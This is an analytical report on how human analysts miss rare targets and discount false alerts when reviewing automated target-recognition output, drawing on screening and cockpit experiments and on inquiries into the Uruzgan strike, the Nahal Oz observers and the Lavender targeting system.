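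Rarity can also matter for each type of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice recognising the rarest items. An analyst who sees tanks every day could overlook a type of launcher that turns up once a year.

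No published experiment appears to have varied how often targets appear for serving imagery analysts. The closest is a simulation of multi-camera surveillance supported by the Army Research Laboratory. Participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and a smaller share when they were repeatedly exposed to threats, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Because events on video don't stay on screen, a result like this cannot show whether participants missed threats because they were rare or because their attention had lapsed.

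### How deferral changes prevalence

A system that defers some cases also changes how rare targets are for the people who review them. Suppose that six of the 600 hourly detections in the running example are real targets, a prevalence of 1%. If four of them are among the 144 deferred cases, prevalence in the queue is 4 ÷ 144, or about 2.8%. In general,

prevalence in the queue = overall prevalence × (share of targets deferred ÷ share of all cases deferred)

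Here that is 1% × (67% ÷ 24%), or about 2.8%. The other two targets are among the 456 detections that the system classifies without human review. If it rejects them, they will be missed.

A prevalence of 2.8% is still low. If analysts missed 31% of the targets in the queue, as Fleck and Mitroff's observers did at 2% without a correction key, they would find fewer than three of the four. Including the two targets that the system rejected, more than half of the six would be missed. Analysts who reviewed all 600 detections with the same miss rate would miss about two targets, but at two minutes a case they would need 20 hours instead of 4.8.

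Deferral can also make targets rarer in the review queue. If the system confidently accepts five clear targets and defers one target along with 143 rocks and lorries, prevalence in the queue is 0.7%, lower than among all detections. A unit therefore has to measure prevalence in its own queue, and measure it again after changing the threshold.

Medical evidence shows that selecting which cases go to human reviewers can make targets more common in their queue. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for deferring cases to reviewers on stored images from 811 patients with biopsy results. Malignant cases made up 32.7% of the whole group but 57.9% of the 76 deferred cases. The rule deferred 44 malignant cases, but the software labelled another 46 benign and did not defer them, so reviewers would not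 have seen those in the queue, however alert they were.

No doctors reviewed the deferred cases in that study, and cancer was far more common in this group than targets would be in most military imagery. The study therefore shows how deferral can change prevalence, but not how well people would judge the resulting queue.

### Inserting known targets

The main remedy is to add test targets so that targets seem less rare. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who detects the image learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

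Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large or lasting the gains are. The records may also have been incomplete. In 2016 the US audit office, GAO, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

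*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and paired searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Chen and Howe describe the procedure as ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, among 1,000 images, 2% of which had targets. Observers missed targets no more often in the rare-target images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same.

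Becker and colleagues scattered test images through the work instead. Students searched for a letter T in 250 real images, 10% of which contained one, and in 50 test images, all of which did. The test images helped them find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every test image contained the same letter, the tests did not help them find the other one. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently tested letter. A military library of test images showing familiar tanks might therefore not help analysts find a new or well-disguised vehicle.

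Chen and Howe found greater drawbacks when they compared tests with double reading, in which two people review every image and a third settles disagreements. With tests, each observer reviewed half as many real images as in double reading and spent the time saved on images with known targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. In a search for tumour-like blobs, observers found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. In a search for letters, the average time they took to answer "absent" rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Most participants were students, and Chen and Howe advised against a hospital trial.

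The time that frequent tests take could be enough to rule them out for a small military team. If the six analysts in the running example received one test for every five real cases, as Becker's students did, the team would have about 173 cases an hour to review instead of 144. Prevalence would rise from 2.8% to about 19%, but utilisation would rise from 80% to 96% and the mean wait from 0.9 minutes to more than seven. Slower "absent" answers would lengthen the queue further.

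Three tests an hour would keep the mean wait at about a minute. They would raise prevalence only to about 5%, which is probably too little to change how analysts search, but they would measure how much analysts miss. Each of the six analysts would see four tests in an eight-hour shift, or 80 in 20 shifts. If an analyst missed 30% of those, the margin of error on that miss rate would be about ten percentage points. A commander could use the miss rate to notice a serious problem, but not to rank analysts who differ by a few points.

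Tests also put trust at risk. A fake launcher could cause harm if it were reported to a pilot or a ground unit, so the system has to reveal the test before any report leaves the queue. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was a test only if the radiologists tried to report it as abnormal. Analysts who know about the tests may begin to treat a real target as another fake, a risk that none of these experiments measured. The tests do not need to be secret, however. Chen and Howe told their observers about the added targets, and the observers still became more willing to report a target.

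## Why analysts dismiss warnings after many false ones

Analysts can also dismiss real targets because so many earlier alerts were false. People with alert fatigue respond to alerts more slowly, less strongly or not at all after receiving many, most of them false. Much of the research concerns hospital staff, whose computers warn them about such things as drug orders. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the concept poorly defined. They distinguish desensitisation to a repeated alert from overload, which comes from the amount of work and the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones.

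Imagery analysts may dismiss warnings for three reasons. In reasoned discounting, the analyst has learned that the alerts are usually wrong and gives them the weight they deserve. An analyst who has lost trust in the alerts gives them less weight than they deserve. An exhausted analyst may still believe the alerts are worth checking, but has faced too many to check them properly.

### Two analysts with equally good alerts

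In a hypothetical case, two analysts use software that is right in one alert out of five, but the first gets 10 alerts an hour and the second gets 200. At 15 seconds a check, the first spends two and a half minutes of each hour on alerts and the second spends 50 minutes. If both know the software well and only the second dismisses alerts without checking them, the likely cause is volume. If both dismiss alerts unchecked equally often, the likely cause is discounting or lost trust.

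If analysts receive new software that is right four times out of five, and see the results that prove it, those who discounted the old alerts because they were often wrong will soon take the new ones seriously. Analysts who have lost trust will keep dismissing them. Exhausted analysts will not benefit immediately if the software still raises 200 alerts an hour, because they need fewer alerts or a rest.

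One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, described discounting alerts without being exhausted by them. The participant said the alerts at their hospital were ineffective and that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

The evidence on alert volume is less clear. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and the nurses with more alerts may also have had worse ones. Another 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies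 of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly harmful effects, and some staff had switched alarms off. But those alarms were numerous and often false, so it is hard to separate exhaustion from the other two causes.

### Why good software can raise mostly false alerts

Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains a target, and that the software flags 95% of images with a target and 5% of those without. For every 1,000 images, it raises 0.95 correct alerts on average and 0.05 × 999, or about 50, false ones. Its precision is therefore 0.95 ÷ 50.9, or 1.9%. In general,

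precision = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]

where h is the share of targets flagged, f is the share of non-targets flagged and p is the prevalence.

Catching every target would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%, as would using the unchanged software in an area where one image in 100 contains a target. The share of alerts that an analyst finds to be correct therefore depends heavily on where the unit uses the system.

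At 1.9% precision, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time but would miss every target the software had found. Whether the alerts are worth checking depends on how long each check takes. At 15 seconds per alert, the analyst would spend about 13 minutes checking alerts for each real target. Finding a missile launcher would justify that time if the analyst could spare it.

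Most experiments on false alerts use software whose alerts are correct at least a quarter of the time. Researchers can only extrapolate from these results to how people would respond to a system whose alerts are 98% false.

### Radar analysts who knew how often the software was right

The most direct evidence comes from *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007), a study of 12 expert radar analysts in the Israeli Air Force. The analysts viewed radar images that each contained 10 to 18 objects. Some were military targets, arranged according to common combat doctrine, and the rest were distractors. The analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target.

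In half the blocks of images, red rectangles marked some of the objects, as target recognition software would. Before each of these blocks, the researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were real targets. This percentage is the simulated software's precision. Each block had 12 images, and for comparison the analysts also viewed mirror images of the same pictures without rectangles.

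| Marked objects that were real | Hits, without marks | Hits, with marks | False alarms, without marks | False alarms, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

Hits rose by 13 percentage points with the best software and fell by about as much with the worst. False alarms moved in the same direction as hits, which suggests that the response criterion changed. The criterion (c), calculated from the average rates with the usual formula, fell from 0.37 to 0.03 at 80% precision, rose from 0.12 to 0.38 at 33%, and barely changed at 50%.

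Part of the gain at 80% precision comes from a low baseline. Without marks, the analysts found a smaller share of the targets in the 80% block than in the 50% block. With marks, they found almost the same share in both.

Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of precision on the change in d′, and concluded that the software had altered the analysts' criterion and not their ability. However, their d′ figures are inconsistent. They subtracted the score without marks from the score with marks for hits and false alarms, but the signs are reversed for d′, so they either reversed the subtraction or swapped the two columns of scores. This matters most at 33% precision, where the printed scores show d′ rising from 1.08 to 1.33 with marks, but the average hit and false-alarm rates imply a fall from about 1.06 to 0.87. (Averaging each analyst's d′ need not give the same result as calculating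 d′ from average rates.) The worst marks may therefore have reduced the analysts' sensitivity as well as making them more cautious.

The analysts knew the precision in advance and saw only 12 images at each level, so they had no time to become exhausted. The experiment shows that they discounted the marks, but not whether they did so by the right amount, because Setter and colleagues do not report what share of all the objects were targets. If half were, a mark that was right only a third of the time would be a reason to doubt that the marked object was a target.

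### Telling analysts how far to trust each alert

Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts a valid estimate of the software's reliability. That would help analysts discount alerts correctly, but a single figure soon goes out of date. The software in the earlier calculation has a precision of 16% in one area and 1.9% in another, so a unit would have to keep measuring precision where it was working. The results at 33% also suggest that analysts using poor software may find fewer targets than they would without its marks, even when they are told how reliable it is, so a unit might do better to turn the marks off.

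Setter and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having the software display a confidence level for each object. If objects with high confidence levels are in fact more likely to be targets, analysts could relax their criterion where that would find more targets and keep it strict elsewhere.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, Spain (2009) had 115 undergraduates look for enemy vehicles and soldiers in simulated radar images, with advice at 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, or with none. A target was present in 75% of the images rated 75%, and the other ratings were equally accurate. Participants' trust and compliance with the advice broadly followed the ratings, particularly when the images were poor.

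Participants raised more false alarms as the system's confidence rose. This may have been reasonable, since it makes sense to say "target" more readily when three images in four contain one. They more clearly erred when ratings were low, trusting the system more than a 25% rating justified.

The system's reputation also affected participants' answers. Spain told some participants that the system came from the nation's top military research firm, and told others that it was a substandard product from a small technical college. The system performed identically in both cases, but participants raised more false alarms when it was credited to the military firm. An analyst can therefore trust a system too much or too little before seeing any of its alerts.

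In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots on a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. Graded alerts, which could signal a possible conflict as well as a definite one, were no better overall than simple alerts. In the first of the two experiments, pilots responded faster to the graded alerts when flying was easy and more slowly when it was hard. Graded alerts give an analyst more to think about, which may be unwelcome when the queue is long.

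### Compliance, reliance and the drone simulations

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is trusting the system when it is silent. He argued that false alarms should reduce compliance, because they show that an alert may mean nothing, and that misses should reduce reliance, because they show that the system can stay silent when it should alert.

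Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested how an alarm's errors affected pilots in simulated drone flights. The pilots flew between waypoints and looked for targets, while the alarm warned them when one of four gauges seemed to show a fault. More missed faults reduced only reliance, the pilots' tendency to assume all was well when the alarm was silent. More false alarms appeared to reduce both reliance and compliance, the tendency to respond when the alarm sounded, but the measurements were not sensitive enough to confirm this.

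Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had alarms that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
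|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| First look at the gauges when busy | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

(The first look is timed from the alarm, or from the fault itself for the group without an alarm.)

All four groups detected every fault when they had little else to do. When they were inspecting a target, those with many false alarms detected fewer than half of the faults, far fewer than the group with no alarm. They took longer to look at the gauges after an alarm, then spent about another 7.5 seconds checking whether it was real.

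These pilots had three false alarms and one miss in a session with only ten faults, so the volume of alerts cannot have exhausted them. The researchers had also told them in advance which kind of error to expect. Their slow response must have come from discounting or distrusting the alerts, combined with the pressure of other work. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had about ten pilots and each pilot faced few faults.

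The alarm prone to false alarms rarely missed a fault, so its silence was a good sign that nothing was wrong. Even so, pilots using it spent about twice as much time checking the gauges as pilots with a perfect alarm, which suggests that the false alarms had also made them less willing to rely on its silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. For one group, the alarm sounded for every fault but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one, so 56% of its alerts were correct. For another group, the alarm gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

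Students whose alarm gave many false warnings still reported 93% of the faults it caught, but they took 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with a perfect alarm and 0.9 for those with no alarm. The students who got false warnings were also worse at telling faults from normal readings. Their d′ was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students whose alarm missed faults and 3.03 for those with no alarm.

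The students controlled the joystick less well even when the alarm was silent, which indicates that they were still watching the gauge. Misses, by contrast, did not affect how quickly students responded to an alarm.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for why students relied less on the system. The frequent alarms may have been distracting, or false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Some of the apparent distrust may also have been preparation, with students looking at the gauge early to be ready for the alarm. This would have been sensible, since the alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials.

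Noticeability does not seem to be the whole explanation. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in noisy images of nine digits. Before each image, a red cue signaled a target or a green cue signaled none. Feedback after every answer made both kinds of error equally visible.

When only 75% of the red cues were correct, students stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of those were correct. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to the red ones. In every condition, students would have done better by following the cues, so they distrusted the cues more than their accuracy justified.

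This one-way effect could overload a team that handles deferred cases. In the running example, the software decides 456 cases an hour on its own and defers 144 to analysts, who can settle 180. If false alerts made the analysts recheck just one in ten of the cases the software had already decided, they would have about 190 cases an hour to handle. The queue would then grow without limit, though the official deferral rate would still be 24%.

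More false alarms can still be worth accepting. In the cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe compared an alert that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses with one that made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert but detected conflicts more accurately and flew better. The second alert missed four conflicts instead of ten, and its precision was only slightly lower, at 72% instead of 78%. Accepting more false alarms is much less attractive when targets are rare, because a small increase in the false-alarm rate can then produce dozens of false alerts for each extra target found.

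### All-or-nothing responses

An average compliance rate can hide opposite behavior among individuals. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students controlled a simulated surveillance drone while software alerted them to people in sets of four photographs. The students had to leave the control screen to check the photographs. The software was correct 70% of the time when it gave an alert and 84% of the time when it gave no alert.

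In the first 25 trials, four students followed more than 90% of the alerts without checking. In the last 25 trials, about 16 students did so, and about 15 followed fewer than 10% without checking. Only about a quarter were still in between.

The second group may have been checking the photographs after each alert rather than ignoring the alerts, since either behavior would produce a low score for following alerts blindly. On average, the students followed 29% of alerts without checking at first and 54% later, so 17 minutes with software that was right most of the time made them more dependent on it rather than fatigued by its alerts.

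An all-or-nothing response is sensible for someone who cannot check whether alerts are correct. If 70% of alerts are correct and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a person who acts on every alert is right 70% of the time. A person who acts on a random 70% of them is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

Schuler and Yang describe earlier work in which Bliss found that slightly under 10% of participants responded in extremes, ignoring alarms that were correct 25% of the time and following those that were correct 75% of the time. In a later review, Bliss reported that people who could not check alarms were much more likely to respond this way. Manzey and colleagues then found in four experiments that access to the underlying information reduced the tendency to disregard alarms, often called the "cry wolf" effect.

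Giving analysts the raw image along with the alert is therefore one of the better-supported remedies, but it helps little if they have no time to look at the image. All the student pilots in the eye-tracking study had the gauges on the same screen, yet those whose system was prone to false alarms still missed more than half of the faults when they were busy. An alert that opens the image at the marked object would save analysts the search, as long as they can also see the area around it.

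### Marks in the wrong place

False alerts can also harm performance by drawing attention away from a real target. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a US Air Force study of this effect, in which 12 volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base searched for a Scud missile launcher. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar experiments.

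Every radar image contained the launcher, a truck chosen because it resembled the launcher, and a smaller van. Participants clicked on the object they thought was the launcher. They viewed 180 images without help and the same 180 with four boxes on each, placed by detection software. In a third of the images with boxes, all four were on background features such as trees. The table shows how often participants found the launcher.

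| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Among scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| On no vehicles | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| On the launcher and the truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| On all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

Averaged over all the images, the boxes made no difference to accuracy, but they raised participants' confidence by 0.3 points on a six-point scale. A team could therefore like its software and feel surer of its answers without finding any more targets.

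See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with entirely false boxes than with none. The fall from 79% to 71% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 79% is an average over all the images. In some images, the software may have missed vehicles that were hard to see, and people would have struggled to find those even without the boxes. Comparing results on the same images with and without boxes would have avoided this problem. False boxes did no apparent harm on open ground, where the launcher was easiest to find.

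See and colleagues chose four boxes because earlier studies suggested that people do not tolerate many more than four false ones. In a 1986 study of radar images, participants correctly designated 67% of targets without help, 90% with one false alarm per image, and 67% with three. In another study, from 1980, accuracy and speed improved significantly only with a single false alarm. Participants found more than four false alarms distracting, but too few disconcerting.

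These limits do not apply directly to other systems, because an "image" has no standard size. Each Air Force image covered an area about 600 metres across. An image from SAIP, the 1990s radar system, would have covered 138 square kilometres and contained about 14 false alarms after all the software's filtering.

Software can reduce the number of alerts by merging them, as SAIP did when it grouped vehicles into likely military units, but merging correct alerts can lower precision. Suppose the software correctly marks five trucks in a convoy and wrongly marks five separate rocks. If it merges the trucks into one alert, the analyst gets six alerts instead of ten, but only one of the six is correct. Precision falls from 50% to 17%, and an analyst who hastily dismisses that one alert misses the whole convoy. Merging works better on repeated false alerts, such as one rock that the software flags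 in 50 frames of video. These are only predictions, because direct tests of merged alerts on analysts are hard to find.

Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by importance and suppressing those that a particular doctor usually overrides. Both have proved feasible at single sites, according to the 2026 review that cites the study of British nurses. Suppression would be risky for imagery analysts because, if an analyst had begun to dismiss alerts about real launchers, the software would learn to hide those alerts.

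A study of airport screeners provides stronger evidence that misplaced marks divert attention. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners at one international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Software marked possible explosives in 80 of the 534 images and was right 48 times, a precision of 60%.

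The three groups of screeners differed only in where the 32 wrong marks appeared. One group saw them all in harmless bags. Another saw them all in bags that had a gun or knife away from the mark, an error the researchers call a miscue. The third group saw 16 of each kind.

Screeners who saw miscues missed knives at a rate about eight percentage points higher than those who saw wrong marks only in harmless bags. The results were less clear for guns, which are easier to recognise. Every group detected at least 90% of the bombs, and the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the software.

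Lost trust therefore cannot explain the missed knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching after they had dealt with the software's mark, though the study did not track eye movements to confirm this. They recommend a second search of every bag that the software marks. The equivalent for an analyst would be to search the rest of the image after ruling on the marked object. This would lengthen the review, but without it, an analyst could overlook a launcher near a possible tank that the software had referred for a decision.

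### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Some professionals continue to respond well despite many false alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 alerts at five American control centres, where the alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

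These alerts had a precision of 53%, almost the same as the 56% that slowed the students in the joystick experiment, so precision alone cannot explain why the controllers coped. A more likely reason is that they were already watching the aircraft. The records show that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert was a backup to their own judgement. They could also quickly see whether an alert was right, whereas the joystick students had to work out the state of a confusing gauge while doing something else.

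Controllers are also trained professionals who know that ignoring a true alert could cause a collision. The students risked only a smaller bonus.

The study compared five centres, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and centres with more false alerts may have differed in other ways. When a controller acts before an alert, nobody can tell how that controller would have responded to it.

False alerts are also more common in some control rooms. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. Their estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they are not directly comparable with the 47%. In one West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts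 of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is a precision of 0.6%, lower than in the example of one target in 1,000 images. The data from the five American centres are not evidence that controllers would keep responding to alerts that are so rarely correct.

The controllers' results are more reassuring for analysts who watch a live drone feed than for those who review deferred images from a queue. Like the controllers, an analyst on a live feed already knows the scene when the software raises an alert. An analyst working through a queue has not seen the scene beforehand and depends on the software to choose what to show.

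## Overload and ignored warnings in real operations

It is harder to tell why someone missed a target or dismissed a warning in a real operation than in an experiment, because workload, tiredness, orders and expectations all act at once. Official inquiries are the best place to start because investigators can question the people involved and obtain recordings, although they seldom measure how busy those people were.

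### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army led the investigation and concluded that American forces had mistaken more than 30 civilians for insurgents on their way to attack a Special Forces team (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010).

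The team's commander could not see the vehicles and relied on a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada. A second group, the "screeners", watched the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst there watched the screen while another typed their conclusions, which the screeners sent on by chat. In Nevada, the crew's intelligence coordinator read the messages aloud, and the pilot relayed them by radio to an air controller with the ground team.

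The table shows how two kinds of report moved along this chain. The entries before 06:00 come from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on McHale's file. The last entry comes from a radio transcript in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011).

| Local time | Screeners' report | Crew's reaction | Pilot's or crew's words to the ground team |
|---|---|---|---|
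| 05:34 | Possible weapon on a man in the pickup | Pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a rifle too | "Possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | Sensor operator doubted that children would be out so early | "Two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Crew thought they saw a struggle at the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" |
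| 07:38 | Two possible children, as the pilot relayed it | Crew judged them older | "Adolescents", "early teens" |

(The struggle may have been the crew's own reading of the scene with the child, or a separate event.)

The screeners also softened their wording. The chief screener, a civilian contractor, told McHale that she had changed "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked 7 to 13 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). She also said that at one point she had reported the vehicles turning away from the American troops. McHale found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had harmed the decision. That seems a little generous, given that the sensor operator replied "teenagers can fight" when the screeners reported an adolescent later that morning.

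McHale blamed the Predator crew and two command posts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes his finding that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless. The command posts failed to analyse the crew's reports and advise the ground commander. Four officers received letters of reprimand, and two junior officers milder letters.

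Overload became part of the public account eight months later, when Shanker and Richtel (2011) reported in the New York Times article *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* that Air Force and Army officials now considered it an underlying cause. The crew had been following video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry called "information overload" an accurate description and said the deaths would not have happened "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

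The crew had a heavy workload, but an overloaded crew should lose reassuring and alarming messages at about the same rate, and this one did not. They reported a possible rifle at once, but they argued about the reports of children and passed on a weaker version within about two minutes. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle.

In signal detection terms, the crew had a lax criterion for "weapon" and a strict one for "child". Overload may have contributed, since busy people tend to fall back on what they expect. But the information about the children, at least, was not lost among other messages.

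The crew wasn't short of time overall either, since they tracked the convoy for three and a half hours and the commander let the situation develop rather than strike early. A night shift also can't explain how they read the messages, because 05:36 in Uruzgan was just after 5 p.m. in Nevada.

Night work is a better explanation for what happened at the Special Forces command post in Kandahar. The captain on duty usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, though this operation was the main one that night. He had been in the post for three weeks with little training, and his three more senior colleagues were asleep. McHale called the captain's work "a pretty passive kind of watching". The post's log has no entries for two hours after 05:36, when the screeners first reported a child. This gap looks like the loss of engagement that experiments find in people with little to do, although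 inexperience would produce the same record, and the captain said he had seen no need to wake anyone.

More analysts would not have helped much. The mission commander in Florida had already doubled every position on the screening team because there were so many people and vehicles to follow. The extra analysts watched the same narrow camera view, and their findings still had to pass through a crew that doubted them. In the capacity formula, a case is settled once an analyst decides it, but at Uruzgan the analysts could not communicate directly with the person who decided whether to fire.

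### The observers on the Gaza border

Israeli soldiers, most of them young women, watched the Gaza border through cameras from a command centre at the Nahal Oz base. After Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, surviving observers and relatives of the dead told interviewers that the observers had spent months reporting unusual activity near the fence, including training by Hamas fighters, and that superiors had dismissed their reports.

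The army's inquiry into the battle for the base supports part of this account. According to Israel Hayom (2025), it records that the observers reported people approaching the fence at 06:29, as the rocket barrage began. The observers were therefore watching, but this is only weak evidence about their vigilance, because a mass attack under rocket fire is much easier to notice than a small change in routine.

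Their alarm had little effect because the base was not ready to respond. Soldiers ran to the shelters, the only procedure they had learned. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the watchtowers were empty and the machine guns were locked in storage. The attackers also knocked out surveillance cameras on the border, according to DW. They killed 53 soldiers at the base, 16 of them observers, and abducted seven more observers, according to All Israel News.

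It remains unclear which officers set aside which of the earlier reports, and why. According to Ynetnews, the army's main inquiries blame a flawed perception of Hamas and intelligence failures at every level, particularly the lack of strategic and tactical warnings. The inquiries were limited because the Shin Bet security service and the police did not cooperate, and many of the officers in charge were also commanding troops in combat, according to Ynetnews' *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*.

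The observers issued the warnings and did not tire of them, but others dismissed them. People sometimes cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, and the officers who received the reports could have had it if fighters had trained beside the fence week after week without attacking. The officers would have learned that such reports, though accurate, were not followed by an attack.

The inquiries give a different explanation, that commanders believed Hamas did not want a war. If they did, they would have discounted the reports from the start, even without earlier false alarms. Under the rule for rare targets, an officer who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 should demand evidence about a hundred times as strong as one who puts it at 1 in 100, if both weigh misses against false alarms in the same way. A wrong belief about Hamas could therefore lead even an attentive officer to dismiss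 accurate reports.

The failure of intelligence at every level favours this second explanation, because the observers' reports were only one source of warning and false alarms from one source would not explain so wide a failure. Shorter watches or better alarms would not have corrected the belief. Letting observers take a warning past the officer who had rejected it might have brought it to someone who doubted the prevailing view, if there was such a person.

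### Twenty seconds for a machine-proposed target

Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an April investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The article's sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people.

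Lavender works from surveillance data, such as phone records, and does not recognise objects in imagery. It is relevant here because it is the best-known case of very short human review. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, whom the article calls B. He said he checked dozens of names a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Several sources said the only required check on a supposed junior militant was whether the person was a man.

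The IDF denies the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but did not say how long an examination takes.

The two accounts conflict over what the software does. Their claims about review could both be accurate, since a directive can require an independent examination that officers cut short in practice. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

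Twenty seconds could be enough for the check B. described, which was to listen for whether a voice was male or female. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not catch a policeman, a man with the same name as a militant, or a man using a militant's old phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants, matching the 10% error rate the officers reported. If 20 of those 100 are women, a check that catches every woman removes 20 names and leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls only to about 8%. Reviewing the same names for longer would not lower it further unless the reviewer looked at different evidence.

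The 10% figure is doubtful. It came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the system. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the rating needed for a strike. The names added this way would probably have had a higher error rate than the sample. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who consults the same data cannot correct its errors.

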